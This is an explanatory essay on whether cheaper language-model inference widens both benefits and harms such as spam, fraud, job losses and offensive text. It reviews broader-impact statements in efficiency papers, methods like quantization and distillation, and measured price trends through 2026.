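# Cheaper language models: wider benefits, displaced jobs and more harmful text

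## The claim that cheaper models spread both benefit and harm

A language model is a computer program, trained on text, that classifies text or predicts and writes it. Running one costs money, and much research aims to lower that cost. Papers in this field often include a short warning near the end that a model that is cheaper to run will reach more people, who will use it for more things, both good and bad. This warning combines several different predictions about users, jobs, crime and offensive text, and the papers that repeat it rarely test any of them.

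### Language models and what they cost to run

Two families of model set the pattern for later ones. BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads text. Developers train it to fill in hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides, then adapt it to sort text, for example to separate spam from ordinary mail. GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", which OpenAI released the same year, writes text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in a text. It writes by predicting the next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens.

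Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the developer pays for it up front. Inference means running the trained model to get an output, and somebody pays for it at every use. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. Training a model of this kind took tens to hundreds of years of computing time on a single GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic. The parameters filled 326 gigabytes of memory, more than any single GPU held, so running the model required several. Each new token also takes another pass through the model, so long answers cost more than short ones.

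The claim that cheaper models spread both benefit and harm concerns the cost of inference, which limits who can use a model and for what, rather than the cost of training, which limits who can build one. The claim applies both to models that analyze text and to models that generate it. Cheaper analysis lowers the cost of filtering spam, but also of scanning private messages. When generating text becomes cheaper, companies can answer customers for less money, and spammers can write spam for less.

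### Where the claim comes from

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI that introduced GPT-3, contains a well-known early version of this claim. They listed useful applications such as code completion, grammar help and question answering, and wrote that GPT-3 could "advance both the beneficial and harmful applications of language models". Their reason was that GPT-3 wrote better text than smaller models, adapted to more tasks and produced writing that was harder to tell from a person's. This reasoning is about better text, and by itself does not establish that cheaper text of the same quality would have the same effect.

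*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion about GPT-3, leaves open how much money and skill misuse would take compared with other ways of reaching the same goals. It also leaves open whether to worry more about profit-driven spammers, who want a lot of low-grade text, or about states, which want persuasive disinformation. Price probably matters more to spammers, who have thin margins, than to states, which can pay for writers.

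In export control, "dual use" describes goods with both civil and military uses. AI researchers mostly use the term more broadly, for anything with both beneficial and harmful applications, so it also covers non-military harms such as fraud. The claim about cheaper models relies on this broader sense.

Such remarks became routine in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. The rule left authors unsure how the statement could affect acceptance. According to one official page, no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but under the call for papers, ethical considerations could lead to rejection.

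Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, collected the 1,899 papers accepted that year, put them in random order and read 300 statements, stopping when further ones added little. The first author sorted excerpts into themes as they emerged, and the three met regularly to check the sorting. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, bias in 24% and privacy in 19%. Effects on work and employment came up in 6.3%, or 19 statements. A further 5.7% described the work as democratizing, meaning it put a technology within reach of more people, and their authors mostly counted this as a gain.

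A few statements in the sample included both parts of the claim, the wider benefit and the wider harm. One team warned that its technique could worsen privacy breaches and heavy surveillance by making the necessary devices more affordable. Another, working on image generation, noted that easier content creation also lowers the technical barrier to making deepfakes. These papers were about neural networks in general, so the claim is not limited to language models.

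Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, covered the whole set, which had fallen to 1,898 papers after one left the proceedings. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and judged the 361 shorter ones by hand. About 10% of papers had opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate reached 24% in optimization, a field close to the mathematics of training, compared with 2% in applications. The average statement was 169 words long, and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", a measure that Ashurst and colleagues call crude.

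Both studies describe what researchers wrote, and neither checked whether the predictions came true. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of them NeurIPS authors, the majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. A low count for jobs therefore shows that few authors thought of jobs or cared to mention them, but it doesn't measure how many jobs were at risk.

In 2021 NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and they introduced a checklist on which authors state, among other things, whether their paper discusses negative effects on society. Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit.

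### What efficiency researchers write

The claim is easiest to examine in papers that aim solely to cut running costs. Frantar and colleagues stored a model's parameters in three or four bits each instead of 16, which let them run a model of GPT-3's size on one GPU instead of five. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used two bits or fewer (*Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression*, 2025). Usama and Jung removed half of a model's layers, the successive steps of its computation (*Beyond Adjacent Layers*, 2026). Yu, Zhang and colleagues merged a model that reasons at length with a terser one (*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, 2026). On a small model, this cut the average answer from 5,276 tokens to 2,126 and slightly improved accuracy.

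Their remarks on impact cover different ground:

| Paper | Benefits | Misuse | Bias | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues, 2022 | Wider access | None specified | Calls for a study | Not mentioned |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Less energy, more privacy, wider access, cheaper research | Disinformation, spam, malicious content, surveillance | May worsen for under-represented dialects and groups | Not mentioned |
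| Usama and Jung, 2026 | Lower cost, local use, less carbon per query | Automated content at scale | Not measured | Not mentioned |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Lower cost, less memory, wider access | Deceptive or harmful content, listed as an omission | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Frantar and colleagues say briefly that their method makes very large models more accessible "for better or for worse". Three years later, Zhang and colleagues described both the benefits and the harms, but they gave no measurements for any of the harms they listed.

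Yu and colleagues answer "No" to the checklist question on positive and negative effects. Their explanation reads like a reviewer's note that nobody acted on. It calls the dual-use risk a "notable omission", since cheaper reasoning could make misuse easier, and encourages the authors to add a section about it. The paper doesn't mention the risk anywhere else.

Usama and Jung argue the point more fully. They write that compression adds no new capability but lowers the cost of misuse already feasible with the full model. They describe this effect as "shared by every LLM-efficiency improvement" and say the capabilities of the underlying model matter more. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a way to speed up models that fill in many hidden tokens instead of writing strictly left to right. It offers a similar defence, that faster generation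 might add to spam and low-quality content but the risk is inherited from existing models.

Usama and Jung expect more organisations to host competitive models locally. But when they halved the number of layers in a model with about seven billion parameters, its average score on five reasoning tests fell from 72.9% to 55.5%. Anyone who saves money this way gets a noticeably worse model, and so less of the promised benefit.

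Compression may also do damage that doesn't show in an average score. In its ethics statement, *Self-Distilled Quantization* (2023) cites earlier work in which compressed models amplified bias and failed badly on a subset of cases while their average accuracy held up. The statement also names wider availability as the advantage of small models, which would mean more people using a model that had become less fair. *EvoPrompting* (2023) likewise lists both the gains from smaller models, such as access, energy savings and educational opportunities, and the toxic and stereotyping text that language models were already known to produce.

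Other papers discuss jobs, mainly papers on dialogue and automation. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) covers systems that carry out a user's request through conversation, which is close to help-desk work. Its impact section predicts that easier deployment would amplify both the benefits and the harms of conversational AI. People would lose less time to telephone menus and web pages, but they might also meet colder service, and frustration in cases that a human agent could have settled faster. The section describes the harm to callers but doesn't discuss what happens to the agents.

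*The economic trade-offs of large language models* (2023) estimates what a company could save with models that suggest replies to its customer service staff. The tools were meant to make the staff's work easier, but the paper's ethics statement acknowledges that a cost-savings analysis could motivate job cuts. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build small, cheap programs to replace repeated calls to a leading model. It warns more broadly that cheaper automation of repetitive tasks could displace human work, and proposes using the test as an early warning so that workers and employers have time to prepare.

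### Who should answer for cheaper misuse

NeurIPS guidance partly excuses efficiency researchers from discussing misuse. In the wording that *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024) and Usama and Jung reprint, authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application, such as the use of better generative models to make deepfakes for disinformation. But researchers who develop "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" need not point out that it could help people train deepfake models faster. The guidance also lists greater efficiency and accessibility among the possible remedies for harm.

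There are decent reasons for the exemption. A general method can serve any application, and its inventor knows no more than anyone else about which ones will follow. Readers learn nothing about a particular paper from a warning that fits every efficiency paper. Forcing authors to write one may also trivialise ethics, and Ashurst and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in the many very short statements of 2020. Some researchers add that their work changes little. One team in the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues read argued that its improvement was unlikely to help misuse of "technology which is already available to anyone". Cheaper models also help people who defend against misuse, such as those who filter spam.

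However, a harmful use that was already feasible may not have been profitable. A spammer may have had access to a capable model for years without using it because the messages earned less than they cost to produce. In that case the price was the safeguard, and an efficiency method lowers it. The fact that every such method has this effect can also be a reason to mention it. Each contribution may be small, but if every author leaves it out for that reason, nobody assesses the total.

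Zhang and colleagues, like Usama and Jung, say their methods widen access. That benefit and the misuse both depend on the price falling and people who could not afford the model beginning to use it. It is therefore inconsistent to claim the benefit while dismissing a warning about misuse as too speculative. The guidance does not settle the matter, since its example concerns faster training and covers cheaper inference only by analogy.

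The exemption looks reasonable for essays on remote misuse, where an efficiency researcher can offer little more than a guess. The case for it is much weaker for bias, because whether compression makes a model less fair is a technical property of the method, and the people who compress the model are well placed to measure it. Frantar and colleagues asked for such measurements in 2022, and four years later Usama and Jung still list them as follow-up work. The dispute over misuse depends largely on the factual question of whether running costs are what holds misusers back.

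### Four claims that evidence can test

Each part of the warning needs its own test, which should compare cases where the price falls but quality stays the same. Such cases are hard to find because new models have tended to become better and cheaper at the same time.

1. Cheaper models bring more benefit. For this to hold, people or organisations that could not afford a given level of performance must start using it and be better off for it. A rise in the number of users shows only the first half.

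2. Cheaper models reduce the number of dialogue jobs, such as those at help desks. Price matters here if the cost of running a model was what kept an employer from replacing staff. Where the model already cost far less than a wage, a further cut changes little, and any job losses more likely come from models that can settle more kinds of request.

3. Cheaper models lead to more deliberate misuse, such as spam, fraud and propaganda. The same reasoning applies. If the writing was the expensive part of a fraud, cheaper writing should produce more fraud. If the hard part is reaching victims or collecting the money, it may produce hardly any.

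4. Cheaper models produce more harmful text that nobody intended. The amount is the number of outputs multiplied by the harm rate, the share of outputs that are harmful by a stated measure. Suppose a price cut triples use and one output in 1,000 is offensive before and after: the amount of offensive text triples, though the model is no worse. If compression also raises the harm rate by half, the amount grows 4.5 times. A provider that lowers its prices through better chips, and leaves the model alone, would cause only the first increase.

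## How running a language model gets cheaper, and by how much

The cost of a token depends on what the hardware costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in that hour:

cost per token = hardware cost per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour

In *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference*, Yu and Shen (2026) ran a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on one GPU at about 57 tokens a second, or roughly 205,000 an hour. Assuming the GPU rents for 50 cents an hour, a million tokens would cost about $2.44. If it could serve ten requests at once, each at the same speed, the cost would fall to about 24 cents. If it then stood idle half the time, the cost would double to about 49 cents.

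Providers can therefore save money by running the model on fewer or cheaper machines, or by getting more tokens out of the machines they have. Memory is usually the obstacle, because a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Input is cheaper because the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that this pass builds a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. The model then reads from the cache and adds to it with each token it writes. Output tokens cost five to six times as much as input tokens at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

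### Making the model smaller

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, but only 35 GB at 4 bits. Yu and Shen used an NVIDIA A40 GPU, which has 48 GB of memory. At 16 bits, the parameters would nearly fill three of these cards, and the key-value cache would probably require a fourth. At 4 bits, the model fits on one card with 13 GB left over. This cuts the hardware bill to a third or a quarter, and the GPU also reads much less data for each token.

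Yu and Shen measured 132 GB before quantization and 37 GB after, close to the calculated figures. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 81.5% to 80.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 61.1% to 63.6%, most likely by chance. The choice of method matters a great deal, though. On a smaller model, they found that two methods that quantized only the parameters to 4 bits gave a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of about 7. Another method, which also quantized the intermediate results to 4 bits, gave 220, making the model practically useless.

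Pruning removes parts of the model. Kim and Awadalla pointed out in *FastFormers* (2020) that deleting scattered parameters makes the file smaller but may not make the model faster, because the hardware still processes the positions they left empty. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers, so there is less to compute. Yu and Shen removed 10 of the 80 layers from their 4-bit model, which saved another 4 GB and lowered its score on GPQA Diamond by about 4 points. When they removed 20 layers, the score fell to 29.8%, little better than guessing among four answers.

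Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small model learns from the probability that the large model gives to each possible answer, which carries more information than the right answer alone. The developer pays for this extra training once and then saves money on every request. However, the small model may copy the large one well on some tasks and badly on others.

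### Getting more tokens from the same hardware

Batching means processing several requests together. The GPU reads a parameter from memory once and uses it for every request in the batch, so ten requests need little more reading than one. Each user may have to wait longer, so providers can charge more for faster responses. Google halves the price for requests sent through its batch service, where customers accept a delay. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price.

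Caching avoids repeated computation. The key-value cache keeps the model from having to reprocess the whole text for every new token, and prompt caching extends this idea across requests. If thousands of requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its help-desk system, the provider can process that text once and reuse the results. The beginnings must be identical because the results for each token depend on the tokens before it, so OpenAI's agent software adds new material only at the end. Google Cloud charges $3.00 per million input tokens for its Gemini 4 Neon model, but $0.15 per million for tokens read from the cache. Caches take up memory that could hold more requests, so Yu and Shen quantized theirs to 8 bits.

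Speculative decoding adds a much smaller model that drafts the next few tokens. The large model checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the tokens that pass the check. When the drafts are mostly right, one pass of the large model yields several tokens instead of one. OpenAI reports that a better draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Rewriting the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, lowered the total cost of serving by 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful model in the family, did much of this work, rewriting kernels and running hundreds of experiments on its own draft model.

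A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts the reduction in computation per token at 18-fold. But all 671 billion parameters still have to be in memory, so the design suits a provider with many machines and many customers better than someone with one GPU at home.

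Better chips lower the cost of all the computing described above. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues assume in *The Price of Progress* (2026) that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Chips can also make models faster without necessarily making them cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service on specialised chips from Cerebras that writes up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed.

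### FastFormers: from $4,223 to $18

Kim and Awadalla, both at Microsoft, showed in 2020 how far such savings could add up. They worked with BERT-type models. Their main example was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which they ran on a rented cloud computer without a GPU. They applied the methods one after another:

| Step | Speed-up from this step | Cost of 100 million requests | Accuracy |
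|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software, 12-layer model | – | $4,223 | 74.0% |
| No padding of short inputs | 3.5× | $1,204 | 74.0% |
| Distillation to 4 narrower layers | 9.3× | $129 | 74.0% |
| 8-bit quantization and merged operations | 2.3× | $57 | 73.4% |
| Several copies of the model in parallel | 1.8× | $33 | 73.4% |
| Structured pruning | 1.8× | $18 | 72.8% |

The speed-ups multiply to about 234-fold. The first required no change to the model, only to the standard software, which padded short inputs with zeros to a fixed length and then processed the zeros. Anyone who already avoided this waste would get a 67-fold speed-up, which is still large for a loss of 1.2 points of accuracy.

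BoolQ was also a favourable case. On ReCoRD, a harder reading test, a distilled model of the same small size scored 34, while the original scored 65. For a competition with seven tasks, Kim and Awadalla chose settings that kept accuracy at BERT's level, and their processor-only system was about 17 times faster overall. The gains from the methods also did not fully combine, since 8-bit quantization sped up the full-size model threefold but the distilled one by less.

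At $18 per 100 million requests, sorting five million messages costs about 90 cents, so running cost was already a minor obstacle to simple classification in 2020. Models that write text were much more expensive to run, and still are.

### How fast prices have fallen

Outsiders rarely know what a provider's hardware costs or how heavily it is used, so studies of how fast costs are falling use prices instead. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because they hold different things constant.

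Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the lowest price per token at which later models matched the scores of leading models on six benchmarks over about three years. Depending on the score, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher for 12 cents.

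The top of that range is somewhat doubtful because it rests on only four models released within seven months. It is based on the price of matching the score that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, got on the same science questions. That price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, about 60-fold, and extending that pace to a full year gives the figure of 900. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are the most recent and may not last.

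Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of completing a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. This matters because newer models often write far more tokens to reach an answer. They took historical prices from archived web pages, multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used, and fitted an equation for each benchmark:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

Here logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score), which gives more weight to gains near 100%, where they are hard to achieve. The term c is the yearly change in price for a given score. Their main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

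From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics it fell 11.7-fold a year, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, was 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 is consistent with no fall. High scores got cheaper much faster than low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

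To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On the science questions, prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. The gap between this and the 5.3-fold fall for all models would then reflect shrinking profit margins on closed models. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.43 a year, and dividing 4.6 by that leaves about 3.2, which the researchers attribute to algorithms. They use the term broadly, to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

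That threefold figure is rough. The source they cite for hardware, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, implies a factor of 1.3, and dividing by 1.3 would give about 3.5. The choice of models affects the result more. For all open-weight models, not just the best value ones, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than better hardware alone should have achieved. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled this work with three estimates based on training and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

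Du's main figure is a 600-fold fall in list price, or about fourfold a year, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. This comparison doesn't adjust for Gemini being a far better model, so it understates how much cheaper GPT-3's level of performance became. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) held a performance score constant and found a 1,000-fold fall in three years. He wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI companies, but the prices he used are public.

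Du also divided models into price tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, while the most expensive models showed no steady fall. That is partly a result of Du's method, which counts a model as a flagship if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the group, so the group's average can't fall below that. But there is other evidence that top prices are slow to fall. When Appenzeller was writing, OpenAI's best model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

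### The price changes of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the large American companies changed prices within weeks of each other. The table gives dollars per million input and output tokens:

| Model | Before | After | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5.00 / $30.00 | $5.00 / $30.00 | No change |
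| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $2.00 / $10.00, due to rise to $3.00 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 permanently | 10 August 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $2.00 / $10.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 | 1 December 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1.50 / $7.50 | 1 January 2027 |

The current prices come from the companies' own pages, and the earlier prices for Luna and Sol come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The two Google models began with promotional prices, so their increases were planned from the start.

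Prices fell less at the top of the range. Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, came out in September at an unchanged $10 and $50, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's next tier became somewhat cheaper. Claude Opus 5 cost $5 and $25 in July, and by October CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026) listed Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. In April OpenAI had priced GPT-5.5 at about double its predecessor, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*. OpenAI's July cuts raised the price ratio between its most expensive and cheapest GPT-5.6 models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1.

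OpenAI attributed Luna's 80% price cut to efficiency, but the figures it gave account for only part of the cut. It gave figures only for the new kernels and the better draft model, which together would lower the cost by roughly 30%. OpenAI also mentioned large savings from spreading requests more evenly across its machines but gave no number. The same engineers worked on Sol's efficiency, yet OpenAI did not cut Sol's price.

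Competition probably explains part of the difference. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Woolf observed that Luna, at its old price, would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Anthropic's decision to cancel a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 is an even clearer case, since that requires no technical progress.

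Prices can also mislead by rising when costs haven't risen as much. Google doubled its price for Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December, but the cost of running the model very probably didn't double. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 252 price changes in one month, 129 down and 123 up. About half returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days, and hardware and software costs don't swing back and forth like that.

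A low price doesn't prove a low cost. Du argues that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can't be inherently expensive, because DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million input tokens for one when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. This is good evidence that OpenAI had room to cut its price. But Du's conclusion follows only if DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss, which a company trying to win customers may well do for a while.

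Whether a low price comes from efficiency or a subsidy hardly matters to a customer at first, but it affects how long the price is likely to last. Savings from quantization or better kernels are permanent, while a subsidy ends when the company stops paying for it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is protected from the resulting price rise, as long as they can pay for the hardware.

### Why a cheaper token can come with a higher bill

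The cost of completing a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and tasks now use more tokens. Providers charge for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, even if the answer is one line.

Agents, which carry out a task through a series of model requests and actions such as searches, also use a lot of input, because each request includes the instructions and everything that has happened so far. A task may take 30 requests. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the thirtieth 30,000. The agent sends 465,000 input tokens in total, although only 30,000 of them are new. If the provider caches all the repeated tokens and charges a tenth of the normal price for them, the customer pays the equivalent of 73,500 tokens at the normal price, which is still more than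 twice the number of new tokens.

The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out a line in Anthropic's documentation stating that Sonnet 5 splits text differently from its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and produces about 30% more tokens from the same input. Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million tokens, a third less than the $3 for Sonnet 4.6, but the saving on the same input text is only about 13%. If Anthropic had gone ahead with the increase to $3, the same text would have cost about 30% more than with Sonnet 4.6, even though the price per token was the same.

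Gundlach and colleagues also found that while the price of reaching any given score fell, the price of running the top-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They explain that if tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much computation, the result costs 10 times more. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the best-value models improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the test constant.

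Token use can also fall. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% at a total cost of $33.27. Three months later GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33, according to OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026). That is a 25-fold saving, even before the July price cut. Luna's tokens were then five times cheaper than GPT-5.5's, so the remaining factor of five must have come from using fewer tokens or reading more of them from the cache. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, and savings on other tasks may be smaller.

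Whether a user's costs fall depends on how good a model they need. A help desk that answers routine questions, or a spammer who writes short messages, can often use a model that performs only as well as the best ones did a year or two ago. The cost of running a model at that level falls several-fold a year. Users who always need the best available model may pay more each year, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that only people and organisations with large budgets could end up able to afford such models.

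## When a lower price leads to more use

A user whose model gets cheaper can do the same work for less money, use a better model on the same budget, or run the model more often. Total use grows only if existing users run the model more often or the lower price brings in new ones. This growth varies widely between activities, and there is less evidence on it than on prices.

### Access and performance effects

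Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple theory of how falling costs spread AI. They write the performance p that someone can get as a function of the money they invest, i:

p = f(i)

Hardware turns dollars into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. The function f covers both steps, and it rises over time because both improve. This has an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year and more people can afford it. It also has a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance each year. For example, a large company might be the first to reach a new capability, which a mid-sized firm can afford later and an individual can eventually afford too. By then the large company has something better, so it keeps its lead even as access spreads.

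The theory is about training costs. One of its examples is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A training budget that is too small buys nothing useful, but almost anyone can afford to run a model for one answer, so users have to decide how many answers are worth paying for. A budget i spread over n requests leaves i ÷ n for each, so the formula becomes p = f(i ÷ n). When f rises, the user can choose better answers (a higher p), as a chemist with one hard problem probably will, or more of them (a higher n), as a spammer probably will.

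Another difference is that nobody can run a better model than the best one available. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) considered a user who spends a fixed amount per token. They assumed that running costs fall ninefold a year, the slowest rate they considered, so the user can run a model nine times larger each year. A model 10 times larger normally takes about 100 times as much computation to train, since developers also train it on more text. The gap between the user's model and the best one therefore closes quickly, until the user can afford the best. The gap closes far more slowly for someone with a fixed training budget.

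They also compared the best score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the best score among models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens. The two scores converged quickly, which supports the theory for tasks that a model can answer directly. The result is weaker evidence for tasks where a model improves its answer by reasoning at length, because a fixed price per token doesn't limit how many tokens the best result takes. Gundlach's later work on benchmark prices found that the cost of the top score kept rising.

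Buyers seem to have used much of the gain from lower prices to get better performance. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price paid per token on the OpenRouter marketplace stayed roughly constant during 2025, while the score of the model producing the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a combined index of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed the same marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026. The price for a given quality fell by 71% a year, but the average price paid fell by only 17%.

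### Performance ceilings

For some tasks, improving a model stops being useful beyond a certain point, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. A ceiling can also come from the task rather than the technology. A voice-controlled device that accepts a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words, and a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases gains little from a better model.

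A ceiling on useful performance weakens the performance effect but not the access effect. The leaders gain nothing from a better model once they reach the ceiling, so their advantage fades as others catch up. Ceilings therefore matter to the claim that cheaper models spread both benefit and harm. When a task needs only modest ability, lower running costs put all the useful performance within reach of small businesses, individuals and criminals. On tasks where a better model always helps, these users get something useful but stay behind the leaders.

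Usage data suggest that a more capable model would add little to many tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 nine-tenths of tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on a capability index, although the best available model scored above 0.7. The average score of the models people used ranged from 0.32 for translation to 0.51 for programming. Translation users paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization, which means making web pages rank higher in search results.

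Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly users abandon a leading model after newer ones appear. The model's share of tokens halved in about nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play, where users write stories or converse with a character. In translation, its share did not measurably decline over the first year. This is partly because translation users were still adopting models long after their release, but it is also consistent with last year's model being good enough for the task.

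Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that costs fall sharply once an open-weight model can do a task, while the best closed models, which only their owners and licensed partners can host, keep making more valuable tasks possible. Use of both open and closed models can therefore grow at the same time.

Competition can make a better model useful even when existing models already do the task well. Pilz and colleagues point out that in trading, law and entertainment, a small advantage over a rival can be worth a lot, however good both sides already are. Some misuse is similar. A modest model may write a good spam message, but if the recipient's filter improves, the spammer may need a better model to get past it.

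### How much of the total cost is the model

Few activities consist only of running a model. A company that uses one to draft reports may also pay someone to check them, and a fraudster has to find victims and move the money. Suppose the model accounts for a share s of an activity's total cost, and its price falls k-fold. The other costs, 1 − s, stay the same, and the model's part shrinks to s ÷ k. Total cost falls from 1 to:

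1 − s(1 − 1/k)

If a model drafts a report for $1 and an editor charges $19 to check it, a 90% cut in the model's price lowers the total from $20 to $19.10, a saving of 4.5%. If the model accounts for $8 of a $10 service, the same price cut lowers the total to $2.80, a saving of 72%.

| Model's share of total cost | Saving when the model becomes 10 times cheaper | Further saving when it becomes 10 times cheaper again |
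|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 45% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 72% | 26% |

The last column is lower because each price cut also reduces the model's share of the remaining cost. Even a free model can't save more than its original share. After several years of falling prices, another cut probably makes little difference to many activities, at least if people use the model as they did before.

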